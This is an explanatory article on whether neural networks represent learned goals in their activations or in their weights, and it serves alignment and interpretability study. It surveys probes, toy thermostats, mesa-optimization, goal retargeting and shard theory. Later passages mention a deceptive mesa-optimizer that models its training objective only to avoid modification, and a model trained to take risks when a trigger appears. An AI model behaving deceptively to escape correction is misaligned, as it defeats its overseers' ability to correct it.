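# Whether a neural network's learned goal would appear as a feature in its activations

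## What it means for a network to represent a goal

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers little by little until the network does well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text or steering a figure through a maze. The trained network can end up pursuing something, in the sense that its behaviour brings about the same kind of outcome across many situations. That outcome is the network's learned objective, or goal, and it may differ from the one its designers intended. If the cheese in every training maze lies in the top-right corner, a network that reliably reaches it may have learned to find cheese or to find the corner, and its behaviour in those mazes is consistent with either goal.

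One plan in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, is to list the things a network represents and search the list for signs of an unwanted goal. This search can find only what the network represents, so its success depends partly on whether a network that has a goal must also represent it. The answer depends on what "represent" means, and people use the word for at least four different things.

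### Weights, activations and features

Weights are the numbers that training sets. They include biases, which are constants the network adds at each unit, and they stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input, so a language model's activations for a recipe differ from its activations for a contract.

A feature is a property that the network represents, such as the subject of a sentence being plural. Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in the activations. The activations at one place in the network form a vector, and the further that vector extends along the direction, the stronger the feature. These directions are not given with the weights, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out, so researchers have to infer them from recorded activations.

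Researchers have two common tools for finding features in activations, probes and dictionaries. A probe is a small model trained to predict one chosen property from the activations. The simplest kind takes a weighted sum of the activations and checks whether it passes a threshold. A dictionary is a learned list of directions, or latents, a few of which add up to a close copy of any given activation vector. In symbols, y ≈ Φx, where y is the activation vector, the columns of Φ are the latents, and x is a list of coefficients that are mostly zero. Researchers don't have to choose a property in advance to build a dictionary. They go through the latents afterward and try to name each one. Sparse autoencoders are the best-known way to build a dictionary.

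### Two thermostats

The alignment researcher Paul Colognese devised a network small enough to check by hand. It is a thermostat whose only input is the room temperature T. Its target is T*, and its two hidden units compute

h₁ = max(0, T* − T) and h₂ = max(0, T − T*).

The network switches on the radiator if h₁ is at least as large as h₂, and the air conditioning otherwise.

Suppose the thermostat's target is 20 degrees. In a room at 17 degrees, the hidden units take the values (3, 0) and the radiator comes on. At 24 degrees, they take the values (0, 4) and the air conditioning comes on. The number 20 appears in neither pair. It is in the biases, since h₁ multiplies the temperature by −1 and adds 20, while h₂ multiplies it by 1 and adds −20. The hidden activations represent only how far the room is above or below the target, so a thermostat with a target of 25 also produces (3, 0) in a room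 at 22 degrees.

Someone who can also read the thermometer can work out the target, because T + h₁ − h₂ equals 20 at every temperature (for example, 17 + 3 or 24 − 4). But no unit in the network computes that sum, and nothing in the network acts on it.

Even the biases do not always show the target plainly. Multiplying the weights and biases that feed the hidden units by 5, and dividing the weights that lead out of them by 5, leaves the thermostat's behavior unchanged but makes its biases 100 and −100. Only the ratio of bias to weight still gives 20. Changing the original network's target to 22 requires altering both biases. If only h₁'s bias goes up to 22, the changeover from heating to cooling moves only to 21.

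A version of the thermostat with a dial takes the setting S as a second input. Its hidden units compute max(0, S − T) and max(0, T − S), and its biases are zero. With the dial at 20, it behaves exactly like the version without a dial. But its target is an activation, so turning the dial to 25 changes the target without changing any weights.

Machine-learning researchers also build agents that take their goal as an input, as a thermostat with a dial does. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, as *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) describes it, the agent's policy has the form π(a|s, g), so the probability of an action a depends on both the current state s and a goal vector g. The goal can be in the same units as the state. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives setpoint tracking, which means holding a process at a chosen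 level, as the common case. A language model that follows instructions is in much the same position, since its task arrives in the prompt.

A goal that never changes can still be stored in an activation, although it doesn't have to be. If the thermostat's dial is glued at 20, or replaced with an internal unit that ignores the temperature and always outputs 20, the network again has a variable that holds the target. This thermostat behaves the same as the one with the target in its biases.

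### Four things people call representing a goal

People who say that a network represents a goal often mean that it represents where the target is. An agent that crosses an unfamiliar maze to reach some cheese needs the cheese's location, and since that location differs from maze to maze, it has to be present in the activations. *High level interpretability*, a research agenda that Colognese co-wrote in 2023, classes this as runtime information and predicts that it will be easier to detect than information that stays the same from run to run. But finding the target's location in the activations is weak evidence about the agent's goal, because an agent that avoids cheese needs the location just as much as one that seeks it. The agenda's detection method cannot tell the two apart.

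A stronger claim is that the network has an explicit goal. This means that a variable inside the network represents the target, and other parts of the network use its value, as they do with the dial setting S.

A value signal is an activation that tracks how good a state or an action is, without indicating what makes it good. The thermostat's h₁ + h₂ is a crude, inverted example, since it rises as the room gets further from the target but doesn't indicate what the target is. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, found a candidate in language models. They trained a probe to predict whether a model's answer would be correct before the model had written any of it, and found that less than 1% of the units at a given layer were enough for the prediction. They then set the top 1% of these units to zero, one layer at a time, in a model with 7 billion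 parameters. Accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% over the four layers they tried, while zeroing the same number of random units left it at 74.6%. Xu and colleagues call this causal evidence preliminary. Even taken at face value, the signal indicates only that the model is likely to succeed, not what counts as success.

Finally, the goal may exist only in the weights, in how the network turns situations into actions. The thermostat with the built-in target of 20 degrees has an implicit goal like this. Philosophers have long debated whether such a system represents its goal, and have used thermostats as an example for decades.

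These are not exclusive, and the thermostat with a dial shows why a complete account of a goal may need more than one of them. The dial holds the number 20, but the signs of the weights make the network close the gap between S and T. If the signs were swapped, the network would heat a room that is too hot and cool one that is too cold, driving the temperature away from 20 even though the dial still reads 20.

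### Three tests

Other fields use the term "representation" just as loosely. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use it and sorts the uses into three levels. At the loosest, an internal state only has to carry information about something. At the next, the information has to be useful to the system or in a form the system could use. At the strictest, the system has to use it. For goals, the distinction between information and use suggests two tests. The first is whether a probe can decode the goal from the activations, and the second is whether interfering with that information changes what the network does. A third test is whether someone can substitute another goal and have the network pursue it competently.

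Decoding is the easiest of these tests and gives the weakest evidence, because a probe can recover information that the network doesn't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on versions of the task in which some linguistic property made no difference to the answer. Probes still recovered the property, sometimes with about 80% accuracy.

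Researchers test whether a network uses the information it encodes by changing its internal values and observing the effect on its output. Geiger and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, swapped these values between runs on different inputs. Their probes had some success at finding the information in many locations, but the swaps showed that only a small number of locations held it in a way that causally affected the output.

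Causal use alone does not identify a goal, though. In the thermostat with the built-in target, copying the hidden activations (3, 0) from a run at 17 degrees into a run at 24 turns on the radiator in a hot room. The hidden units affect the behaviour, but the target is still 20, and the air conditioning comes back on at the next reading. The replacement test is harder to pass because changing one variable, with the rest of the network left alone, must lastingly change what the network aims for. A network that passes is retargetable, and one proposal for making capable AI systems safe depends on finding such a variable and overwriting it.

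At least one goal inside a language model passes all three tests. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a coding model short lists of sub-tasks, such as checking whether a list of words contains a palindrome. Just before the model began the next sub-task, they recorded the outputs of 122 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. They then injected those outputs into a separate run of the same model and asked what operation was in progress. Using outputs recorded three tokens (roughly, word fragments) before the code for the next sub-task started, the model described that sub-task correctly more than 90% of the time. When they transplanted the outputs from a Python program into a C++ one, the model carried out the same operation in C++ about 87% of the time. These figures are somewhat generous because another language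 model did the grading and gave credit for partial matches, but the sub-goal is still decodable, used and replaceable. The prompt supplies this sub-goal, which changes from one step of the program to the next.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found less clear evidence in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. Their agent, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, had to walk across a grid to a goal square. A nonlinear probe identified the goal square 83% to 99% of the time, depending on the size of the grid, although it tended to mark neighbouring squares as well. But patching the activations of a single layer, at the kind of text position where the probes had worked, did not change the agent's moves. Patching had an effect only when they changed every layer at once, and then only at the tokens that described the grid or at the token just before the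 answer. The probe also decoded only the goal's location. The instruction to reach the goal was the same for every grid, so no probe could detect that part of the goal.

### Why decoding proves nothing about a constant goal

Suppose someone wants to confirm that the first thermostat represents its target. They record its hidden activations at a thousand different temperatures, label every recording "20", and train a linear probe, which predicts the label as w·a + b, where a is the vector of activations. With w set to zero and b set to 20, the probe predicts every label correctly without using the activations. It would be just as accurate on an untrained network or on random numbers.

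If a network's goal G is the same in every recording, no probe can get information about it from the activations A. The activations cannot carry more information about G than there is uncertainty about G to begin with (formally, I(A; G) ≤ H(G)), and here that uncertainty is zero. Even the loosest of the three levels of representation that Baker and colleagues describe excludes constant functions, though it counts any other function of some data as a representation of that data.

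The standard safeguards lead to the same conclusion. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed comparing each probe's score with its score on a control task that only the probe itself could have learned, so that a large gap between the two is evidence about the network. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the idea to language models, and one of its controls shuffles the real labels among the examples. If a thousand labels all read "20", shuffling them changes nothing, so the real and control probes both score 100% and the gap is zero.

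The obvious remedy is to vary the goal. This is easy in a network with a dial. Without one, researchers have to compare networks that have different goals, which has proved difficult. Colognese and his co-author tried this with a network whose goal was the top-right corner of the maze. They found the corner's location in its activations, but also in those of all their other networks, including one that pursued cheese.

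Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, looked for goals in the weights instead. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because too many different sets of weights realise the same goal. The thermostat suggests a more modest reading, that the goal may be encoded in a relation between the weights that the classifiers failed to learn. Rescaling the thermostat's weight and bias gives endless pairs of values for a target of 20, all with the same ratio of bias to weight, but a classifier that receives only the raw numbers has to learn that the ratio determines the target.

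Like a probe, a list of features can fail to reveal a network's goal. A good dictionary for the first thermostat's hidden activations would have one latent for "too cold" and one for "too hot". Both labels would be accurate, but someone could understand every entry without learning that the thermostat's target is 20 degrees.

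## The view that a capable network holds its goal in an explicit, replaceable form

A thermostat does so little that two biases are enough to hold its target. But some alignment researchers argue that a network capable enough to do well in many unfamiliar situations probably has to plan, and that a planner needs something to judge its plans by. If they are right, the goal is a distinct part of such a network, and anyone who found that part could read the goal or replace it.

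### Optimizers and their objectives

Much of the vocabulary for this view comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on "some objective function that is explicitly represented within the system". A training process is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective.

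The definition depends on the algorithm inside a system, not on its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't optimizing for anything because it runs no search. The definition can be hard to apply to a trained network because, as *Searching for Search* (2022) points out, researchers have clear examples of search but no good general account of it.

Every mesa-optimizer has an explicit objective, but only because a network without one doesn't qualify. The definition also leaves open where in the network the objective is. An objective function takes a plan and returns a score, and fixed weights can compute such a function. Hubinger and colleagues write the network's policy as

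π_θ = arg max_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)],

where θ stands for the network's parameters, so the mesa-objective O_mesa is itself something the parameters determine. The activations of such a network might contain only the plans it is considering and their scores. The scores would be value signals, and the standard behind them would stay in the weights. An objective can therefore be explicit in this sense without any variable that holds it.

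### Why training might produce search

Hubinger and colleagues argue that varied tasks favour search. Suppose there are N kinds of situation, each of which calls for a completely different policy. Training has P bits of optimization power to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. Some of it can go into tuning the network's responses to each kind of situation. The rest can go into building a search procedure, which then supplies x bits of its own in whatever situation the network meets. If that procedure costs f(x) bits to build, each situation gets a total of

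(P − f(x))/N + x.

Training has to divide its tuning among N kinds of situation, while the search procedure applies all of its x bits to the current one.

The paper leaves f unspecified. For example, if P = 1,000 and f(x) = x², the best value of x, the number of bits supplied by search, is N/2, where N is the number of kinds of situation. Search should then supply 5 of 102.5 bits in total when there are 10 kinds of situation, and 20 of 35 bits when there are 40. Hubinger and colleagues call their formula a toy model and say that many of its assumptions are questionable.

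Hubinger and colleagues also argue that search is a compact way to store a complicated policy. A list of every turn in a long maze takes more information to write down than a general method for solving mazes. A training process biased toward short descriptions might therefore produce a network that can solve any maze, even if it trained on only one. A bias toward fast networks has the opposite effect, because it rewards working out shortcuts during training instead of searching every time. They expected mesa-optimizers to appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and offered theoretical considerations rather than examples.

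### Retargeting the search

The alignment researcher John Wentworth based a safety proposal, "Just Retarget the Search", on this view in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). The proposal depends on two assumptions.

The first is that the network has an internal concept of something people would want it to pursue, such as human values or what the user intends. Wentworth bases this on his natural abstraction hypothesis. *Alignment Targets and the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2023) summarises it as the claim that many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same high-level abstractions. His example in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) is a gas in a box. Collisions between molecules soon make detailed knowledge of their motion useless for prediction. Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume still help to predict the gas's behaviour, so a human and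 an alien would both come to describe the gas with those quantities.

Wentworth's second assumption is that the argument for mesa-optimizers is correct, and that the search process training produces is general-purpose, so that it can work towards many different targets. Given both assumptions, the proposal has three steps:

1. Find the network's internal concept of the chosen target.
2. Find the search process.
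3. Point the search at the concept, by rewiring the network or by setting the search's input.

The two options in the last step edit different things. Setting the search's input overwrites an activation, much like turning the thermostat's dial. Rewiring changes weights, and it could work even if no activation ever held the goal, as long as the part that determines the goal is separate enough to replace.

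If the proposal worked, a network could not end up with a goal its designers hadn't chosen, although they would still have to choose a good one. Wentworth thinks the first step may be closer to writing out the target in the network's own concepts than to picking a concept from a list. He also expects researchers would have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, before a badly aimed search became capable. He wouldn't want to try the method on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. Even so, retargeting was still the last step of his alignment plan at the end of 2025.

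### A slot for the current problem

The proposal depends on a search process that accepts different goals, and it isn't obvious why a network trained towards a single goal would have one. Wentworth's answer, in *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), is that good planners break problems into smaller ones. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a path-finding algorithm finds routes to places in between, such as Sacramento or Portland, instead of listing complete routes and comparing them. Each shorter route is another route-finding problem, so the algorithm can call itself with a different start and end.

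This leads to the view that the activations contain an explicit goal. The smaller problems depend on the map and on what the search has found so far, so training cannot specify them all in advance. If the same machinery handles them all, it needs a slot where it can read the current problem. The slot's contents change while the network runs, so they have to be activations. Overwriting "Seattle" with "Denver" in that slot would then give the planner a new destination.

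A network could do without the slot if it had a separate copy of the planning machinery for every problem it might meet. That would take far more parameters, and Wentworth expects training to favour compact solutions.

People seem able, to some extent, to use the same planning machinery for different goals. Wentworth describes an acquaintance whose job included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and moderating online debates. He did most of these tasks only once but still did a decent job. It is hard to see how he could have done so if each task had needed its own planning machinery.

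Ivan Vendrov had argued in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) that training would not favour search, because search uses too much computation and memory. Wentworth's post changed his mind considerably, but he replied that recursion favours a reusable planner only in recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly. A transformer, the design behind most language models, passes its activations through a fixed series of layers, each with its own weights. A planner in the tenth layer therefore can't call itself in the twentieth.

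This objection is weaker for a language model that reasons in text before it answers. The whole network runs again for every new token, so the model can write down a subproblem and then work on it with the same weights.

Vendrov also doubted that training favours compact solutions in the sense Wentworth needs. He thought the usual methods favour small weights rather than short descriptions. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, had unpublished mathematics suggesting that the two might be roughly equivalent, but neither settled the matter.

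### Would the heuristics survive a change of goal?

The most detailed criticism came from Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, in the comments on Wentworth's proposal. Shah thought that the systems that people should worry about would probably not contain a retargetable search, partly because search takes a lot of computation. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then its performance would depend mostly on coming up with good candidates. Changing how the model ranks its candidates wouldn't necessarily change which ones it comes up with.

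Wentworth replied that Shah was describing brute-force search. An algorithm such as A*, a standard pathfinding method, uses a heuristic to estimate which options are promising and ignores most of the others. Shah knew this but thought it made retargeting harder. A powerful planner's heuristics would be highly specific to its goal, so anyone who changed the goal would have to change the heuristics too, and it wasn't clear how to do that.

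Wentworth answered that a planner can generate its own heuristics by relaxing constraints: it ignores some of them, solves the easier problem and uses that solution as a guide to the original. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the heuristic |p − g|, the straight-line distance between the current position p and the exit g. If the exit moves, only g changes. Similarly, someone with a full calendar can start planning either a shopping trip or a holiday by looking for free time. Heuristics like these depend much more on the environment than on the goal, so Wentworth expects them to remain useful after the goal changes.

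Shah then asked which of two designs Wentworth had in mind. In one, the whole AI is a search with a single permanent goal. Shah saw no reason why training wouldn't fill such a system with shortcuts for that goal. In the maze, for example, if the exit never moves, a stored table of the true walking distance from every square is a far better guide than straight-line distance, but it doesn't help in reaching a different exit.

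In Shah's other design, search is a subroutine, and the rest of the AI decides what to use it for. The subroutine keeps receiving new goals, but the goal that matters for safety is in the rest of the AI, which sets them. Wentworth said his picture was closer to this design, except that much of the choice of subgoals happens within the search, through recursive calls.

Shah wondered what there would be to retarget in that case. Shah thought something in the AI must be deciding what to search for, and Wentworth seemed to be proposing to replace it with a fixed goal. Shah asked why training wouldn't already have done this, with reward as the fixed goal, if it could be done without crippling the AI. Wentworth replied that he wanted to change only the "outermost call", the original problem from which the search derives all its subproblems. The search would still set its own subproblems.

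Shah accepted that a trained network could plausibly have this structure, and that his argument about efficiency didn't clearly apply to it. He still expected real systems to rely mostly on heuristics tuned to the domains they were trained on, with search in a minor role. The remaining disagreement was about what training produces, and neither of them had experiments to settle it.

Another commenter argued that goal-specific heuristics are so useful that training will produce them, and gave the chess engine Stockfish as an example. Stockfish searches through possible moves, and someone could in principle give its search a new aim, such as having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game. But its methods for judging whether a move is likely to win and its tables of solved endgames would no longer help, and it would need to learn or compute replacements for both.

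The reply was that specialised systems like Stockfish aren't general intelligences, and that most of the danger comes from general ones. This is a fair answer to the chess example, but the commenter pointed out that a general system can also be much better at some things than at others. Humans are general, and find it easier to climb mountains than to play Go. A retargeted AI might pursue its new goal much less well than its old one, which would matter if it had to compete with AIs that hadn't been retargeted.

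Stockfish also shows that a system can have a goal in two forms at once. Its search uses explicit rules to recognise a win, while its endgame tables help it win but don't specify winning as the goal. Replacing the explicit goal would not change anything the system had built around the old one.

### The outermost goal

Wentworth's argument from recursion gives a good reason to expect subgoals in the activations, but much less reason to expect the outermost goal there. The slot that holds a subgoal has to be variable because the subgoal changes from one subproblem to the next, whereas the outermost goal of a trained network may never change.

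Suppose a delivery robot always has to return to the same depot. Its route planner calls itself on one intermediate stop after another, so those stops have to appear in its activations. The depot might appear there too, if fixed weights write it into the planner's destination slot at the start of every journey. But the weights might instead pick a suitable first stop directly from the robot's position, in which case the planner would receive a series of sensible stops and the depot would never be in the slot.

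Pressure for a compact network favours writing the depot into the slot, since the planner already exists and needs only one more input. Pressure for speed favours the direct method, because a problem that comes up on every journey is the one most worth solving in advance. Hubinger and colleagues expect both pressures during training, and the recursion argument gives no indication of which would be stronger.

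This difference affects whether researchers can read the goal. They can't train a probe on a goal that never changes in their recordings, but the robot's stops do change. If the depot passes through the same slot in the same format as the stops, researchers could train a probe on the stops and then use it to read the depot. They could also overwrite the depot with another address. If the weights determine the first stop directly, the probe would still work on every stop but wouldn't find the depot.

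The outermost goal need not be constant in every network. Hubinger and colleagues describe a mesa-optimizer whose objective "points to" its model of what its training rewards. The goal's content could then change as the mesa-optimizer learned more from its inputs, so the content would be in the activations, though the pointer could stay fixed in the weights. They also describe a deceptive mesa-optimizer that models the training objective just as well, but only to avoid being modified while it pursues something else. Finding the training objective among a network's concepts would therefore not show which of the two kinds it is.

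Commenters on *The Plan − 2025 Update* again discussed the gap between temporary and permanent goals. One thought that, with at most a few centuries of philosophy and neuroscience, people might learn to edit someone's brain to make them interested in a mathematics problem for ten minutes. Giving the person a new lifelong goal seemed far harder to this commenter, because existing values are spread messily across the mind. Another replied that people can ask themselves what they would do if they had completely different goals, and that the resulting plans are not much worse than their usual ones, so an edit might start such reasoning and keep it going. After a few hours' thought, the first commenter was somewhat more hopeful about well-defined research problems, if losing about an order of magnitude compared with full effort was acceptable, but had still found no edit that seemed likely to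 last.

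## The view that goals are built into weights and habits of action

The delivery robot always returns to the same depot, so training can build the address into its weights, just as the first thermostat's biases hold its target. On this view, someone could search all of a network's activations and never find its final goal.

The main argument for the view is that a network doesn't need an activation to represent a goal it pursues in every situation. An activation is useful because it can differ between inputs, which lets later layers respond differently to different inputs. A variable that always has the same value can't do this, and a constant in the weights can replace it. The argument doesn't apply to a task given in a language model's prompt, since that changes from one prompt to the next.

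### A constant activation is a changed bias

Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W and then adds biases b. If some earlier part of the network always adds the same goal vector g to x, the layer computes

W(x + g) + b = Wx + (Wg + b).

The right-hand side describes a layer that receives no goal vector and has biases Wg + b. This is why the thermostat with its dial glued at 20 behaves exactly like the one with 20 in its biases.

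The two networks give the same output for every input, so no behavioural test can tell them apart. For a constant goal, "the goal is in the activations" and "the goal is in the weights" can therefore describe the same function.

A network with a goal vector g in its activations and one with g built into its weights can still differ in how easy they are to edit. In a transformer, many layers read the same running total of activations, and each has its own weight matrix, so moving g into the weights means changing the biases of every layer that reads it. Someone who finds g can replace it once, but someone who finds only the biases has to change all of them consistently.

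The equation also assumes that the layer reads x + g directly, but most language models rescale activations first. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule that Llama models use, in which a vector h with d components becomes √d · h/‖h‖, where ‖h‖ is its length. The contribution of g is then √d · g/‖x + g‖, which depends on x. Suppose g is (0, 12). If x is (9, 0), the sum has length 15 and the goal component is 12/15 = 0.8 before multiplying by √d. If x is (16, 0), the length is 20 and the component is 12/20 = 0.6. No fixed bias added after the rescaling can reproduce both. The equivalence is exact only if g is added after the rescaling, although it is a good approximation when ‖x + g‖ varies little.

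A network can keep a constant's contribution steady by making the constant very large, and language models do something like this. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few activations in LLaMA2-7B are up to about 10,000 times the typical size and nearly the same for every input. Setting four of them to zero cut the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their average values left it at 68.94%, so accuracy depended on these activations but not on their variation across inputs. When the researchers trained a small GPT-2 model with explicit biases in its attention mechanism, it performed as well as the standard version and the huge activations never formed.

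These constants help control attention, and nobody has shown that they encode goals. But they show that training sometimes puts a constant in the activations, so we can't assume one won't be there just because it needn't be. A small change in architecture can determine whether it appears.

### Tendencies that fit in one vector

The closest thing to a goal that researchers have found in this form is a preference for risk. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to consistently choose either the risky or the safe option in invented scenarios. They trained only a small set of extra weights at one layer. What those weights added to the activations lay along almost the same line whether the text was a training example or an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar.

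They also trained a single constant vector in place of the extra weights, adding it at the last token before the answer. This worked at least as well. The model could even describe its own attitude to risk, though the training examples had never labelled it. The vector is close to a changed bias, but not identical to one, because Gemma rescales that layer's output.

A constant vector can also produce behaviour that depends on the situation. In another experiment, the model learned to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. Adding one vector, whether or not the trigger was present, was enough for the model to get nearly every held-out example of the same kind right. Wang and colleagues have preliminary evidence that the vector changes which earlier tokens the model attends to, so that the model picks up the trigger if there is one. The part that training added is therefore the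 same in both cases, though someone who saw the model's behaviour change might look for a variable that switches its goal.

*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that adding constant vectors to a model and training only those vectors improved mathematical reasoning nearly as much as retraining the whole model, in almost all the model and dataset combinations it tested. The paper's working assumption is that such vectors amplify abilities the model already has. If so, a small constant can steer a network only because the rest of the weights already implement those abilities. These experiments also study tendencies added to a model after it was trained, and the goals a network learns during its original training may not be so compact.

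### A planner with no goal variable

A network can search through plans and still have no variable for its goal. Colognese's second toy agent moves a mouse through a maze that contains a yellow star and a red gem. It simulates where each possible sequence of moves, up to some maximum length, would leave the mouse. It then scores each outcome with a value function and carries out the sequence with the highest score. The function receives the coordinates of the mouse, the star and the gem, and computes

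V = −(|mx − sx| + |my − sy|),

where (mx, my) is the mouse's position and (sx, sy) is the star's. If the star is at (6, 3), a plan that leaves the mouse at (2, 5) scores −(4 + 2) = −6, and one that leaves it at (6, 4) scores −1. Only a plan that ends at the star scores 0.

Four hidden units are enough to compute V, because |u| = max(0, u) + max(0, −u). Their incoming weights are all 1, −1 or 0, and their outgoing weights are all −1. None of these numbers is specific to stars. The star is the goal because the network compares the star's coordinates with the mouse's and gives the gem's coordinates weights of zero. Swapping the weights on the star's coordinates with those on the gem's would make the mouse go to the gem.

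The activations contain the star's location, but they also contain the gem's. Colognese suggests isolating the value function, V, and searching for the inputs it scores highest. V reaches its maximum of 0 whenever the mouse and the star share a square, wherever the gem is. The search needs to return several of these inputs, because a single input with all three objects on the same square would fit a gem-seeking agent equally well.

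Before running the search on a real network, researchers would have to find the value function, recognise its output as a score and work out what its inputs stand for. These steps would be harder than the search itself, and Colognese thought that finding and recognising the function would be hardest.

A learned value function might also give its highest scores to very strange inputs. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes operation plans, a classifier estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Given enough proposals, it might choose a plan in which staff clean the operating theatre forever and never operate. They use the example to argue that an inner objective need not be the system's goal, because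 the system's behaviour also depends on which plans the language model proposes. The example is also a problem for Colognese's method, since the best-scoring inputs may never occur in practice.

### From targets to habits

The planner at least confines the goal to one function. Training can instead spread the goal through the whole policy by storing the actions that achieve it. If the delivery robot's weights store the correct turn for every junction, they don't need to store the depot's address. Someone could infer the address from where the turns lead, but there would be no vector g to extract and no single set of biases to shift.

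The AI researcher Beren Millidge calls this amortised optimisation. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), Millidge contrasts it with direct optimisation, in which a system works out a good response to each situation as it arises, as a chess program does when it searches through moves. An amortised system does the heavy computation during training, when it learns a mapping from situations to responses. Using that mapping takes little compute, but the mapping may fail in situations unlike those in training.

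Millidge's case for expecting amortised goals is mostly about efficiency, much like Shah's objection to retargetable search. A system that can switch to any goal has to keep information that matters only for goals it doesn't currently have, and it can't take shortcuts that suit only one goal. *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) concludes that a clean separation between a goal and the machinery that pursues it is one extreme of a trade-off, and that people shouldn't expect it by default.

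The same argument is compatible with some planning. The Go program AlphaGo uses learned habits to suggest promising moves and then searches among them. Millidge expects advanced AI to be a similar hybrid that relies mainly on amortised optimisation, but is very unsure about this.

### Shard theory

Pope and the alignment researcher Alex Turner developed a theory in which a mind has many such habits and no single goal behind them. They published it in 2022 as *The shard theory of human values*, an account of how people come to value things. Values are "contextually activated influences on decision-making", which Pope and Turner call shards, according to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner was then a postdoc. If someone enjoys seeing a friend smile, their brain strengthens the thoughts that led to that moment, such as the decision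 to meet up. Over time this produces a shard that favours similar decisions in similar situations.

Shard theory makes a different prediction about AI agents from the view that they learn one objective. An agent trained in mazes where the exit is red and always somewhere in the right half might learn to seek exits. Under shard theory, it could instead learn two influences, one that adds 1 to the score of any move to the right and one that adds 3 to the score of any move towards something red. With nothing red in view, the agent goes right. With a red object on its left, it goes left, because that move scores 3 and a move to the right scores 1. The agent is competent at both moving right and reaching red things, but no part of it encodes the goal of reaching the exit.

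Under shard theory, the activations of such an agent can still be informative. The red shard is active only some of the time, so something in the activations has to track whether a red object is in view. A probe might find that variable, and might even find the push to the left, but neither would be the agent's whole goal.

In later work on maze-solving networks, Turner made the theory more specific, predicting that researchers could tell which goals would be active in a situation from the rewards an agent had received in similar ones, and that each shard would consist of smaller circuits they could manipulate separately. One critic objected that shard theory was only a new name for the common assumption that networks are bundles of heuristics, not a hypothesis, and that it neglected how rational agents might emerge from those heuristics. Turner replied that the theory was about heuristics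 that interlock to build intelligence, not a collection of shallow statistical rules. Turner also admitted burning out before getting past the introductory material, and moved to experiments partly because no one had yet confirmed that real systems had shards.

Belrose and Pope (2024) go further, arguing that an AI learns context-dependent heuristics and that a "goal" is a description people may choose to give to the resulting behaviour. They cite Millidge's efficiency argument against a separate slot for goals. One commenter objected that training might produce such slots for the same reason it produces networks that generalise, since both are ways of compressing what the network has learned. This objection is close to Wentworth's argument for general-purpose search, and the disagreement is again about which kinds of compactness training favours.

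In *Operationalizing the definition of a shard*, Jacob Drori suggests a way to measure shards. Pope and Turner define a shard partly by the similar past rewards that produced it, so Drori would record the changes that reinforcement learning makes to a network's weights and train a sparse autoencoder on them. Each of the autoencoder's latents would be a candidate shard, represented as a direction in the weights. Drori has not run the experiment, which would be demanding because each recorded change can have as many entries as the network has weights.

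### Value signals without a visible goal

Even a goal that exists only in the weights has to affect behaviour through the activations. If the delivery robot turns left at one junction and right at another, its activations must differ between the two, because its weights are the same at both. *High level interpretability* similarly argues that any agent that selects actions to reach a target must have a criterion that separates actions that lead there from actions that don't. Researchers may therefore find a value signal even if they never find a variable for the goal. For example, Colognese's planner has no "seek the star" variable, but it computes −6 for one plan and −1 for another.

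A planner that compares outcomes needs a score for each of them, but a network that runs on habits only has to favour one action over another. Anyone can observe that preference in the network's output, which is the best reply to the claim that implicit goals are invisible. However, the preference doesn't guarantee that the network also represents how good its position is. Such networks commonly turn action scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give probabilities of about 73% and 27%, and so do scores of 102 and 101. The network can therefore choose well in both promising and hopeless positions without any activation that tracks which kind of position it is in.

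Belrose pointed out in a comment on *High level interpretability* that a network's activations never contain more information about anything than its raw input does. A picture of the maze, for example, already determines how far each square is from the star. A probe that finds a value signal such as this distance therefore shows only that the network has put it into an easily readable form.

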